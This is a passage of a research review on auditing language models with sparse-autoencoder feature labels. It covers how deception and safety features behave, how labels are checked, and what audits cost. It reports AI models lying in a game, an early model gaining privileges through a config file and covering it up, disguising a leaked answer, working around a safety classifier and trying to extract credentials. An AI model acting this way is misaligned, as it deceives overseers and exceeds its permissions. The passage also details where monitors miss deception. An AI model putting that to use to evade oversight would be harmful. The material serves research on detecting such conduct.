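A small error can still contain something important. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment that split a model's representation of a concept into a small component, typically with 6% to 7% of the variation, and a large remainder. Swapping the small component for that of another concept put the other concept among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with only 5% when the remainder was swapped. This shows that the share of variation explained is a poor guide to how much of a behaviour a dictionary covers,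 although the experiment did not test whether an SAE would capture the small component.

An auditor who already knows about a dangerous behaviour can replace the model's activity with the dictionary's reconstruction and see whether the behaviour persists. If it disappears, the dictionary has probably left out something the behaviour depends on. This test doesn't help with a behaviour nobody has seen yet.

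## What labelled features have caught and missed in safety tests

To test whether labelled features reveal bad behaviour, researchers need other evidence of what the model did. In such tests, labelled features have helped people work out what was happening in suspicious episodes, but they have also failed to activate while a model lied or gave a harmful answer.

### Deception features that stayed silent

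In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) built a game, based on the party game Secret Hitler, in which lying is the easiest way to win. The model reads an invented transcript in which it secretly leads one side and needs to be elected president. In round six the other players ask it directly which side it is on. The rules forbid lying, but nothing enforces them, and the new president can pardon a liar. All 38 models tested lied at least once, though some played only twice.

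To see what happened inside Gemma 2, they searched the labels of a 16,000-feature Gemma Scope dictionary for words such as "deception" and "manipulation". This is step 2 of a label-based audit. They then checked whether the features they had found were active during the lies:

| Label | During the lies |
|---|---|
| Deception and betrayal | Mostly silent |
| Deception and manipulation | Mostly silent |
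| Falsehoods in political speech | Mostly silent |
| Misinformation in news contexts | Mostly silent |
| Secrecy in interactions | Reliably active |

An auditor watching only the first four features would have missed most of the lies. Some of their labels may still be accurate, since a feature for misinformation in the news shouldn't fire when a player lies in a game. The secrecy feature's success is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the whole game is about secret roles and the feature might fire just as often when a model answers honestly. DeLeeuw and colleagues leave further control conditions to future work.

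The features that did not activate may respond to deception as a topic rather than to the act of lying. Templeton and colleagues distinguished between knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying. An explainer given stories of betrayal will write the label "deception and betrayal", but a convincing lie doesn't mention betrayal. The features also did not activate on some examples from an earlier experiment in which an AI stockbroker hid its insider trading from its managers, though Gemma was only reading those lies, which another model had written.

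DeLeeuw and colleagues also tried to stop the lying by changing features in Llama 3.3 70B. They hand-picked more than 100 features with labels about deception, identity, scheming and related subjects. Turning the deception features all the way down never produced an honest answer. The same method, applied to a feature for bananas, did stop the model from mentioning them.

There were three exceptions, which the study reports in an appendix:

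- Fully suppressing three features at once sometimes prevented the lie, but badly damaged the text.
- Turning up "people falling for deception or trickery" made the model lie on prompts where it was otherwise honest.
- Turning up "articles and linking words in formal declarations" produced guilty admissions that read like public apologies.

The second exception suggests that at least one deception label was related to the feature's effect. The third exception is a feature that no search for deception would have found.

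If changing one feature fails to stop a lie, that is weak evidence against the feature's label, because other features may also contribute to the lie, as the first exception suggests. The prompt also included a direct instruction to play ruthlessly to win, which changing a single feature may not be enough to override. Bananas are an easier target because the model can avoid the word.

### A success without labels, and its limits

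The same study reports a more encouraging result on insider trading. DeLeeuw and colleagues gave a Llama 70B model 149 prompts that invited it to trade on inside information. They sorted its responses by whether it made the trade, found a trade without making it, or did neither. The last group, which they called "refusal", was the largest. In plots of the feature activations, the trades and refusals formed separate clusters. They concluded that unlabelled activation patterns can reveal what labels for deception miss.

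The evidence for this is weak. The plots separate making a trade from refusing, which is already clear from reading the response. They don't test whether the model lied about the trade. The study gives no accuracy figure for new responses. With about 65,000 features and only 149 prompts, some features would differ between the groups by chance.

In a smaller Llama model, the features that differed most had sensible labels, such as "securities market regulation", "financial trading transactions" and "trade execution code patterns". So the labels described the subject of the text well, as they had for bananas, but the study found no equally good labels for lying.

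### Whether the labels or the features were at fault

The deception features may not have activated in the game because their labels are wrong, because the dictionary has no feature for this kind of lie, or because the model treats the lie as an ordinary move in a game. DeLeeuw and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the problem lies in the labels or the features.

To narrow down why labelled features miss lies, researchers can ignore the labels and train a classifier on all the features at once, using answers already known to be lies or truths. If it detects lies about as well as a classifier trained on the model's raw activity, the dictionary has kept the relevant information. The labels, or the way people search them, would then be the more likely problem.

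Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, made this comparison for Gemma 2 27B, using a dictionary of 131,072 features. They trained classifiers on 1,000 examples from a dataset of fabrications, omissions and exaggerations, then tested them on four other kinds of lie. The table gives the AUROC, here the chance that a random lie gets a higher score than a random honest answer:

| Kind of lie | Raw activity | SAE features | Ceiling, raw activity | Ceiling, SAE features |
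|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claiming to be something it is not, such as human | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Denying that it knows the user's gender | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Choosing wrong answers in a harmful context | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Denying that it knows how to do something hazardous | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.79 | 0.76 |

The ceiling is an optimistic estimate of what a detector could achieve. It comes from a classifier trained on the same kind of lie as the test, and the classifier uses the model's activity after a follow-up question about whether the last answer was deceptive.

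In every row, the SAE features did about as well as the raw activity. Moustafa and colleagues did not run significance tests, but the largest gap is only 0.05, so the dictionary seems to have lost little of the information about lying. A missing feature is therefore a less likely explanation for why the labelled features stayed inactive in the game, although the game study used a smaller dictionary. Better labels would not necessarily solve the problem, because a classifier can combine weak evidence from thousands of features, none of which would be accurately labelled "deception".

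The score of 0.35 in the last row is worse than guessing. The classifier had learned from ordinary lies, and it tended to rate false denials of hazardous knowledge as more honest than truthful answers. In another model, Mistral Small 3.1, the equivalent score at a similar depth was 0.13. A feature labelled "deception" could have the same problem.

### Labelled features for harmful topics

Harmful topics should be easier to label than lies, because the topic is visible in the text. *Safe-SAIL* (Weng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) labelled 1,758 safety features in Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model. The features cover pornography, politics, violence and terror.

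Their method addresses two of the weaknesses of ordinary label-based audits. They trained their dictionaries on questions and answers about these four topics, and made risky content a quarter of their labelling corpus, because rare concepts often lack examples. They also selected the features before writing any labels, so a bad label could not cause them to miss a feature at that stage. For each concept, a language model rewrote queries to remove the concept while changing as little else as possible. They kept the features that fired on enough of the original queries and on few of the rewritten ones.

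The number of safety features depended heavily on how many features the SAE could use per token. At one point in the model, a dictionary with 200 active features yielded 1,160 safety features. One with 2,000 yielded none, although it reconstructed the model's activity far more accurately. Weng and colleagues suggest that less sparse dictionaries have fewer features for small areas of meaning such as safety. An auditor who chose the dictionary with the lowest reconstruction error would therefore have had no safety features to work with.

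The labels were only moderately good. DeepSeek-R1, the best of three explainers, produced labels with an average simulation score of 0.33. About 80% of labels scored above 0.2, the level Weng and colleagues treat as interpretable to people. A correlation of 0.33 accounts for only about 11% of the variation in a feature's activity, so a typical label may name the right topic but is a poor guide to when the feature will fire.

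Two of their cases show how a feature that barely fires can mislead. In the first, they asked the model 50 times about the main function of each of 20 adult websites. Three features tracked the model's recognition of adult content across most of the sites. They barely fired on OnlyFans, even though the model usually identified it as an adult site. Weng and colleagues suggest that the model either relied on other features or only weakly associated the site with adult content. The first explanation seems more likely because the model answered so consistently. An auditor who trusted the three features would have wrongly concluded that the model did not know what the site was.

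In the second case, the model refused an English request about selling a child for sexual exploitation but gave a harmful answer to a Hindi version. Three features for sexual exploitation and trafficking were active on the English prompt. On the Hindi prompt, one fell from 0.62 to zero, another from 0.47 to 0.18 and the third from 0.42 to 0.34.

This is a useful clue to the cause of the failure, because it suggests that the model did not fully recognise the request in Hindi and so did not refuse it. But the same features would work poorly as an alarm for misbehaviour, because a feature that helps the model refuse will naturally be less active when the model fails to refuse.

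The four topics do not include sabotage. Weng and colleagues list deceptive alignment, where a model pretends to share its developers' goals, as future work.

### Monitoring the training of Claude Mythos Preview

The most detailed published use of SAE features on a frontier model is in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic released only to selected partners. Anthropic trained an SAE on one layer, about two thirds of the way through the model, and used its features to monitor transcripts from the later stages of training:

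1. **Choose the features.** An automated pipeline built pairs of contrasting texts for concepts such as deception, unsafe behaviour and reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is graded). It used them to find the matching features. Investigators added others that they had noticed while reading transcripts.
2. **Flag transcripts.** For each sampled transcript, they recorded how strongly each chosen feature fired at its peak. They flagged the transcript if this was in the top 1% compared with a reference set.
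3. **Remove uninteresting cases.** Claude sorted the flagged transcripts into groups. The pipeline dropped groups in which the model was only reading about the concept or writing fiction about it.
4. **Review the rest.** People read the most worrying groups.

Like Weng and colleagues, Anthropic chose most of its features by their activity. The labels mainly helped people understand why the pipeline had flagged a transcript. Beside each feature's label, the card shows the feature's strongest examples and the words it promotes, so readers can check the label.

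The sweep searched transcripts using only the features that someone had chosen, so no other feature could flag a transcript, however dangerous that feature was. Steps 3 and 4 were also necessary, because a top-1% threshold flags some harmless transcripts by design. If 50 features each independently flagged 1% of ordinary transcripts, about 40% of those transcripts would have at least one flag.

The pipeline found real misbehaviour. A "strategic manipulation" feature fired while the model searched the file system for information about how its work would be scored, and the model eventually found that information. In another episode, the model had a task to do in a web browser but opened the application finder to run commands directly on the computer. Features for "security bypass" and "snooping and stealthy investigation" fired as it did so.

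A third case was more ambiguous. A bug had left the model without a tool for deleting files, so it emptied them instead, and a feature for guilt over moral wrongdoing fired. The solution was valid, but Anthropic worried that rewarding it might teach the model to ignore restrictions. The card describes these as a few examples out of many and does not estimate how many episodes the pipeline missed.

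### What the features added to known incidents

Anthropic also studied episodes that already looked suspicious, including two cover-ups by early versions of the model. In the first, the model lacked permission to edit some files, so it found a way to run code with higher privileges by putting it into a configuration file. It designed the code to disable itself afterwards. A comment in the code gave the innocent reason of keeping later file comparisons clean.

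The features pointed to a different motive. "Strategic manipulation" features fired as the model ran the clean-up commands, and a feature for concealed or deceptive actions fired as it wrote the line that activated the exploit. The labels were useful here because the code alone fitted either explanation. But the model had also called the approach "sneaky", so the features were not the only clue.

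In the second cover-up, the model had instructions not to read certain database records, which contained the answer to its task. An overly broad search returned the answer anyway. The model submitted the leaked number without saying where it came from, and widened the margin of error to make it look "tight but not implausibly tight". Features for avoiding suspicion and strategic manipulation fired at that point. Here too, the model's written reasoning revealed the cover-up, so the features confirmed what a careful reader could already see.

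The labelled features added more in a third episode, in which a safety classifier stopped the model from writing a dangerous permissions setting into a script. The model planned to leave a place where the user could add the setting. Features for secrecy and evasion fired, although the text mentioned neither.

Anthropic compared this with descriptions from a second tool, a model trained to describe internal activity in words. These suggested that the tested model considered its workaround legitimate. Anthropic concluded that the features showed the model getting around a check, but did not show that it thought this was wrong. Someone who read only the labels could easily have assumed bad intent.

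The second tool is a useful comparison, but it isn't fully independent because it reads the same model's activity. Anthropic warns that the tool can invent details, and considers a concept well supported when it appears consistently across several tokens.

In the case of the leaked answer, Anthropic also noted that no concerning features were active when the model wrote the overly broad search, and took this as a sign that the leak was accidental. That may well be right, because the model was debugging an unrelated problem at the time. But the lack of active features adds little evidence, since most of the deception features in the game were inactive during obvious lies.

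Anthropic also suppressed and amplified some features to test their effects. In one episode, the model lacked the credentials to sign a code change and tried to extract them from the memory of a running program. A feature labelled "unsafe and risky code" was active. Suppressing it made the model stick to ordinary methods. Amplifying it also reduced the search for credentials, because the model more often refused to continue. In some other episodes, moderate amplification made the bad behaviour more common and stronger amplification made it rarer. Anthropic thinks such features represent both the action and the fact that it is bad, but the label does not indicate which of the two dominates.

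SAE features were sometimes less useful than other tools. Anthropic tested them alongside directions for emotions and personality traits, which it had built by comparing the model's activity on contrasting texts. The three groups that reliably changed how often the model took destructive actions were all emotion or personality directions.

Anthropic also found that the effects of individual features often changed late in training, so a label checked on one version of a model may be out of date by release. These case studies may be out of date too, because they all come from early versions. Anthropic did not see the cover-up behaviour in the final version.

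### A blind test with a planted problem

Anthropic's investigators had suspicious episodes to start from, but the four teams in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) did not. Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit errors in reward models, which grade answers during training, and to hide this. The teams then investigated the model without knowing its hidden objective.

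Three teams found it. Their methods included examining SAE features, trying to provoke bad behaviour and analysing the training data. The fourth team, which had no access to the model's internals or training data, did not find it.

This result is encouraging for the use of features in an investigation, but it provides little evidence about labels in particular, because the successful teams had several tools and the training data contained direct evidence of the objective. The test also had only one planted problem, so it can't be used to estimate how often an audit would miss one.

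### What an alarm and a silence are each worth

A feature can be good evidence when it fires and poor evidence when it does not. As an invented example, suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is lying in a given transcript. A set of deception features fires on 20% of lies and 1% of honest transcripts. If the features fire, the chance of a lie rises to

(0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.01) ≈ 69%

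If they stay silent, it becomes

(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.99) ≈ 8%

An alarm is well worth investigating, but getting no alarm barely changes the auditor's estimate of the chance of a lie. To lower that chance to 1% when there is no alarm, the features would have to miss no more than about 9% of lies. None of these tests measured a miss rate that low, and in the game four of the five features missed most of the lies.

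The evidence therefore supports using labelled features to guide an investigation, in which people can check the transcript whenever a feature linked to a danger activates. Inactive features, or a search of the labels that finds nothing, are not enough to rule out a danger.

Anthropic's current priorities fit this conclusion. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), the company's interpretability team used to focus mainly on fully understanding models by breaking them into interpretable parts. It now gives more weight to work that can help with safety soon, such as monitoring for misbehaviour that a model does not put into words and finding the causes of known incidents. The team made this change partly because newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning.

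Interpretability is also only one part of Anthropic's recent safety assessments. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), the company rated that model's risk of unsafe behaviour in high-stakes situations as low, also drawing on monitoring during training, reviews of internal transcripts and external testing. Mythos 5.2's outputs more often expressed suspicion of being in a test than those of earlier Claude models, which makes good behaviour in tests less reassuring. This makes evidence from inside the model more valuable, but it doesn't make an inactive feature more reliable as evidence.

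## Checking labels with agents, several explainers and people

If fewer labels were wrong, a search of the labels that finds nothing would be better evidence that the feature is absent. Researchers have built several tools for finding and repairing bad labels, which cost from less than a cent to several dollars per feature. Each tool catches only some of the faults.

### Telling a bad label from a bad feature

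A better explainer can fix a bad label, but a feature with no clear meaning needs a better dictionary. FADE, a tool from Puri and colleagues, helps to tell these two problems apart by giving each label four scores. Two of the scores are clarity, which is high if new text written from the label activates the feature, and purity, which is high if the strongest activations all fit the label.

Responsiveness uses the same rated passages as purity. It measures how well the feature's activation separates passages that express the labelled concept from those that do not, on a scale from 0 (no separation) to 1 (perfect separation). Suppose 10 of 500 passages express the concept, and 20 unrelated passages activate the feature more strongly than any of them. Responsiveness is still 0.92 because the 10 passages rank above the other 470, but purity is only 0.21 because most of the strongest activations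 are unrelated to the label.

The fourth measure, faithfulness, tests the label against the feature's effect. The model continues 50 passages while the researchers multiply the feature's activation by various factors, and a second model judges which continuations express the concept:

F = max(R_max − R₀, 0) / (1 − R₀)

R₀ is the share of continuations that express the concept with the feature switched off, and R_max is the highest share at any setting. If the share rises from 4% to 28%, faithfulness is 0.24/0.96, or 0.25.

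Different faults leave different patterns:

| Pattern | Likely fault |
|---|---|
| Low clarity, high responsiveness and purity | The label has the right subject but is too broad |
| High clarity and responsiveness, low purity | The feature has other meanings that the label omits |
| Low on all three | The label is wrong or the feature is incoherent |
| Low faithfulness only | The label describes the trigger but not the effect |

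One Llama 3.1 8B feature shows the second pattern. Its label, about names such as "Bryson" and "Brianna", had a simulation score of 0.77 and did well on clarity and responsiveness, but its purity was close to zero. The feature also fires on the word "is" in some contexts and on certain patterns in code.

The third pattern is ambiguous. One Gemma Scope feature fires on line breaks, which Puri and colleagues had removed from their corpus, so their explainer labelled it as mathematical expressions and numbers. The label is useless even though nothing is wrong with the feature. A second label, written from a different corpus, would help settle such cases. If several independent labels all fail, the problem is more likely to be the feature.

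FADE also has a gap that matters for safety. To save computation, Puri and colleagues measured faithfulness only when clarity and responsiveness both reached 0.5. They therefore skipped this test for features whose triggers are hard to describe, including any whose effects would have been easy to describe.

Labels fitted worse in larger dictionaries. Average clarity fell from 0.57 with 16,000 features to 0.46 with 65,000 for Puri and colleagues' labels, and from 0.43 to 0.29 for Neuronpedia's. Puri and colleagues suspect this is because features become more specific as dictionaries grow, which Gao and colleagues had warned about. If the trend continues, labels will be even worse in dictionaries with millions of features.

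### Agents that test and revise their labels

An agent can use a failed test to write a better label. Han, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *SAGE*, had GPT-5 run the following loop:

1. Read a feature's ten strongest examples and propose four possible labels.
2. Write a test sentence for each label and measure the feature's activation on it.
3. Accept the label, reject it, refine it, or write another test to find out why the prediction failed.
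4. Repeat until every label has passed or failed, then combine the accepted ones into a description.

This catches over-broad labels like "the word 'stop'". Neuronpedia labeled one Qwen3-4B feature as English negative contractions ending in "n't". The feature did not activate when the agent tried "won't" and "don't", so the agent narrowed the label to "can't". The agent also confirmed that a sentence about a door lock had no effect on another feature, which was about locks that coordinate parallel code.

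Han and colleagues compared the agent with single-pass labels in the style of Neuronpedia, on ten features from each of four layers in three models. Averaged over the twelve layers, the share of new sentences that strongly activated the feature rose from 30% to 59%, but the correlation between predicted and real activations rose only from 0.64 to 0.71. The agent had practised on something very close to the sentence test, so the smaller gain is probably the better guide to how much the labels improved. The sentence test also favours narrow labels, because sentences based on just one of a feature's two meanings can still activate it every time.

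In *From Input to Output*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) built a newer agent called DAFI, which writes one label for the trigger, one for the effect and one for the connection between them. Its trigger test includes texts just outside the label's meaning, a form of hard negative. On 100 Gemma 2 2B features, DAFI scored 91% on this test and SAGE scored 78%. DAFI's effect labels scored 67%, compared with 28% for a single-pass method. But DAFI kept revising its labels until they passed these same measures, so its scores are inflated. GPT-5.6 Sol judged the effect labels again from the same evidence and agreed with 87% of the pass-or-fail decisions.

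Among 215 features whose trigger and effect labels both passed, the two meanings differed for 71%. Many of the differences are mild. For example, one feature fires on tourism and promotes the names of destinations. For 7% of the features, the evidence did not establish any connection. One of these fires on "progress" and promotes British forms such as "whilst".

DAFI can also search for activating text without a corpus. It puts each token in the vocabulary into a short template and records which tokens activate the feature. Starting from this evidence, it scored 88.5% on the trigger test. The method could find activating text for some features that never fire on the labelling corpus, but a few words of context will not activate a feature that depends on a long conversation.

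The evidence for a third agent is much weaker. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, had a model revise a single-pass label up to four times and ranked the versions on seven measures. A revision ranked first for 64% of features with GPT-4o mini, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet.

Much of this apparent improvement could be luck, because each original label competed with up to four revisions. If all five labels were equally good, a revision would come top 80% of the time by chance. Claude's revisions came top for 50 of 60 features, only two more than the 48 expected by chance. GPT-4o mini did worse than chance. On the larger of its two samples, the original label came top for 39% of 1,500 features, about twice the expected share, which suggests that its revisions usually made the label worse.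 A fair test would compare the original with one final revision on fresh text.

### Keeping more than one label

If two labels with different meanings both score well, and neither beats the other on every measure, the same agent reports both and flags the feature as polysemantic (having several meanings). One Gemma feature kept the labels "coding snippets and equations" and "terms related to medical research and methodologies", so an auditor could find it by searching for either. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando illustrate the flag with only this feature, so its accuracy is unknown.

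*Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* always writes five labels, one for each group of similar passages. It measures how similar the five labels are and treats low average similarity as a sign of several meanings. On GPT-2 XL neurons, the best of the five labels had an AUROC of 0.85 for distinguishing text written to match the label from ordinary text, compared with 0.64 for OpenAI's single labels.

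Part of that gain comes from choosing the best of five labels. When the researchers gave each neuron labels that belonged to other neurons, the average label scored 0.52, close to guessing, but the best of five still scored 0.65. The method hardly worked for SAE features. The best of five labels scored 0.57 on GPT-2 Small and 0.54 on Gemma Scope, no better than a competing method that writes only one label.

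Extra labels could still help an audit, because a search can find a dangerous feature if any one of its labels mentions the danger. They also make the search more likely to flag harmless features. If each label had an independent 0.5% chance of a false match, a search over five labels per feature would falsely flag about 2.5% of the dictionary, or 250,000 features out of 10 million.

### Three explainers, three scores and three experts

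Agents still leave the final judgement to a model. Kim and colleagues built DECODE to involve people without asking them to read every feature. They used a dictionary of 16,384 features for Gemma 2 9B. Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite each labelled every feature, and each label received fuzzing, detection and embedding scores.

Three interpretability researchers then worked through the dictionary separately, in three stages:

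1. **Compare similar features.** The expert looks for pairs that split one concept at an arbitrary boundary.
2. **Judge the labels.** The expert compares 20 activating examples with the phrases on which the explainers agree.
3. **Find the cause of each failure.** The expert decides whether the explainers missed a surface pattern or a shared context, or whether the examples have no coherent pattern.

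At each stage, a classifier learned from the expert's decisions and suggested which features to inspect next. It began with typical cases, moved on to uncertain ones, and ended with cases where it disagreed with two other classifiers. It then applied the expert's judgements to the rest of the dictionary.

The first stage catches a fault that testing one label at a time cannot reveal. One feature fired on words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", while another fired only on "state". Both labels were reasonable, and an expert did not notice that the first feature arbitrarily skipped "state" until they read the two features' examples side by side.

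The experts made 138 to 168 decisions each, in about two hours. After the classifier had extended their judgements, the dictionary looked like this:

| Diagnosis | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well explained | 51% | 46% | 45% |
| Incoherent feature | 43% | 45% | 46% |
| Explainers missed a surface pattern | 0.4% | 7% | 5% |
| Explainers missed a context | 4% | 1% | 4% |
| Arbitrary split | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.3% |

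Incoherent features made up 84% to 89% of the failures. If so, better explainers would repair only a small part of this dictionary. But "incoherent" here means that an expert found no pattern in 20 examples. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that features with several meanings, and features best described by their effects, may need their own category. An auditor shouldn't discard this group as noise, because a dangerous feature with an obscure trigger would probably end up in it.

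To measure accuracy, Kim and colleagues built a reference set of the 233 features to which at least one expert had personally given a final diagnosis. The rule that used only scores correctly identified just 10% of the incoherent features and classed 58% as well explained. Experts identified 67% to 87% of the incoherent features in their sessions. The rule was better than the experts at finding arbitrary splits and well-explained features, so its main error was accepting too many features as well explained.

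The next table gives the macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores of the five diagnoses so that rare ones count as much as common ones:

| Source of the diagnoses | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Rule using scores only | 0.36 |
| One expert's full session | 0.37 to 0.41 |
| One expert, inspected features only | 0.60 to 0.65 |
| One expert, classifier's extensions only | 0.23 to 0.29 |
| Two experts | 0.50 to 0.54 |
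| Three experts | 0.62 |

Three experts together made many more correct diagnoses than one, mainly because they had inspected every reference feature between them and so didn't need the classifier's guesses. Replacing those guesses with human judgements produced a net gain of 158 correct diagnoses, while majority voting added 9. A single expert was about as accurate as the group on features that the expert had inspected. Inspecting a feature therefore works much better than extrapolating from other features.

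The reference set may contain errors. One author made the final judgements after reading a diagnosis and reasons from Claude Opus 4.8, so the set partly reflects how that author and that model applied each category. The classifier selected many of the features because they were difficult, which probably makes its extensions look worse than they would on typical features. Only 16 reference features had a missed surface pattern and 11 had a missed context, so the scores for those two categories are very uncertain.

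The order in which people see the evidence also matters. One expert usually read the explainers' shared phrases before the examples, and later changed three diagnoses to "well explained". Kim and colleagues attribute this to anchoring and recommend that reviewers study the examples first. Auditors should probably do the same, because reading a phrase such as "software maintenance" first may keep them from noticing other patterns in the examples.

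### What it would cost to check 10 million features

DECODE's sessions took 371 minutes in total and produced 279 final diagnoses by direct inspection, or about 1.3 minutes each. At the $70 an hour that Kim and colleagues paid, that is $1.55 per feature. Preparing the reference set took about two minutes per feature.

For the agents, the main cost is tokens. By Liu and colleagues' count, DAFI used 0.76 million per feature and SAGE 0.80 million. Claude Code, a general coding agent, used 13.3 million when they gave it the same task without a budget, and scored 94% on the trigger test, on 25 features. The table prices these tokens at 34 cents per million, the rate used earlier for Llama 3.1 70B:

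| Check | Per feature | 10 million features |
|---|---|---|
| Detection score, Llama 3.1 70B | $0.006 | $59,000 |
| Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's agent, GPT-4o mini | $0.006 | $61,000 |
| FADE | $0.03 | $280,000 |
| DAFI | $0.26 | $2.6 million |
| One expert | $1.55 | $15.5 million |
| Claude Code, no budget | $4.50 | $45 million |
| Three experts | $4.65 | $46.5 million |

The cost estimates for the agents are probably too low for a serious audit. Han and colleagues ran their agent on GPT-5, which is much more expensive than Llama. At $10 per million tokens, DAFI would cost about $76 million. The FADE estimate assumes a small model on processors rented at a dollar an hour, and a frontier model would cost more to run.

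A large developer could afford some of these sums, but finding enough people would be harder than finding the money. Inspecting every feature would take one person about a century, so any realistic plan has to use models for most features and people for a small share.

### Checking everything lightly or a subset hard

Suppose a developer has about $250,000 to spend on a dictionary with 100 dangerous features. The labels reveal the danger for 70 of them and look harmless for the other 30. The success rates below are invented.

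Under the first plan, the developer searches the labels and pays three experts to inspect each flagged feature. The search flags 50,000 features, including 70 of the 100 dangerous ones, and the plan costs about $230,000. If the experts recognise 95% of the dangerous features they see, they find 66 or 67 of the 70, but none of the 30 that the search missed.

The second plan starts with a light check of everything:

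1. Score all 10 million labels, preferably against hard negatives, for about $59,000.
2. Have an agent write new labels for the worst 5%, which is 500,000 features, for about $129,000.
3. Search all the labels again and have one expert inspect the 52,500 flagged features, for about $81,000.

Suppose the worst 5% include half of the 30 mislabelled dangerous features, the agent's new labels reveal 70% of those, and one expert recognises 80% of the dangerous features. The developer then finds 56 of the 70 and about 8 of the 30, for a total of about 64.

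The two plans find almost the same number, so the choice depends on how many dangerous features have harmless labels. If that share is h, the plans find

0.95(1 − h) and 0.8(1 − h) + 0.28h

of the dangerous features. The light check comes out ahead once h is above about 35%. In the DECODE study, about half of all features lacked a good label, and dangerous features are probably harder to label than most, so the true share could easily be higher than that. This favours spreading at least part of the budget over the whole dictionary.

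An over-broad label such as "software maintenance" may score so well on the light check that the agent never examines it. Both plans would then miss the same feature.

A developer can also choose the subset without using labels. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's system compares activity on different groups of prompts and picks out features that respond much more to one group. With harmful prompts, it found four such features across three layers of Gemma 2 2B. This method can still find a feature whose label sounds harmless. But it finds only features that respond to the chosen prompts, so it misses dangers that nobody thought of or that the prompts don't trigger. Hard checks should therefore cover features flagged by their labels, features flagged by their activity, and some features chosen at random.

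### Planting features with known meanings

A developer most needs the success rates in that comparison, and it can estimate them with planted features. It adds features whose meaning it knows, runs the normal audit without telling the reviewers which ones it planted, and counts how many pass the audit.

The quickest way to test the labelling and review process is to add artificial entries to the dictionary. For example, a developer might write a rule that makes an entry fire whenever a piece of code switches off a log. The explainer then labels the entry from its activating examples, as it would any other feature. This tests the corpus, the label, the search and the reviewer, but not whether an SAE would have learned the feature. To test that, the developer has to train a harmful behaviour into a copy of the model, train a new dictionary on the copy, and use interventions to find out which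 features drive the behaviour. This takes far more work, so there will be fewer test cases.

Suppose a developer plants 300 entries and the audit misses 60. The miss rate for features of this kind is then about 20%, probably between 16% and 25%. The developer can also trace each miss to its cause. Perhaps 15 entries never fired on the corpus, 33 received harmless labels, and reviewers wrongly cleared 12. Better explainers could help only with the 33. If an agent's new labels exposed 20 of them, and reviewers recognised all 20, the miss rate would fall to 13%. The developer could then judge whether the agent was worth its price.

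Planted features tend to be easier to find than real ones, so some planted features should fire very rarely, depend on long contexts or fail to fire on many rewordings of the same idea. A planted feature that fires on every mention of sabotage would be much too easy to find.

Developers can also plant wrong labels to test the light check. PRISM did a simple version of this by swapping labels between neurons, but random swaps produce obvious errors. A harder test would be to give a feature known to disable safety checks the label "software maintenance" and see whether any of the scores fall.

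In the closest existing test of an agent, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's system found two of four neurons that other researchers had identified by hand. The neurons help a small model trained on Python code close quotation marks. The system missed one because it was looking for differences between single and double quotes, and that neuron fires on both. It missed the other because it measured activity at the wrong point in the model. Two out of four is consistent with true success rates from about 7% to 93%. The system also had prompts grouped by type of quotation mark, a hint that an auditor looking for an unknown danger would not have.
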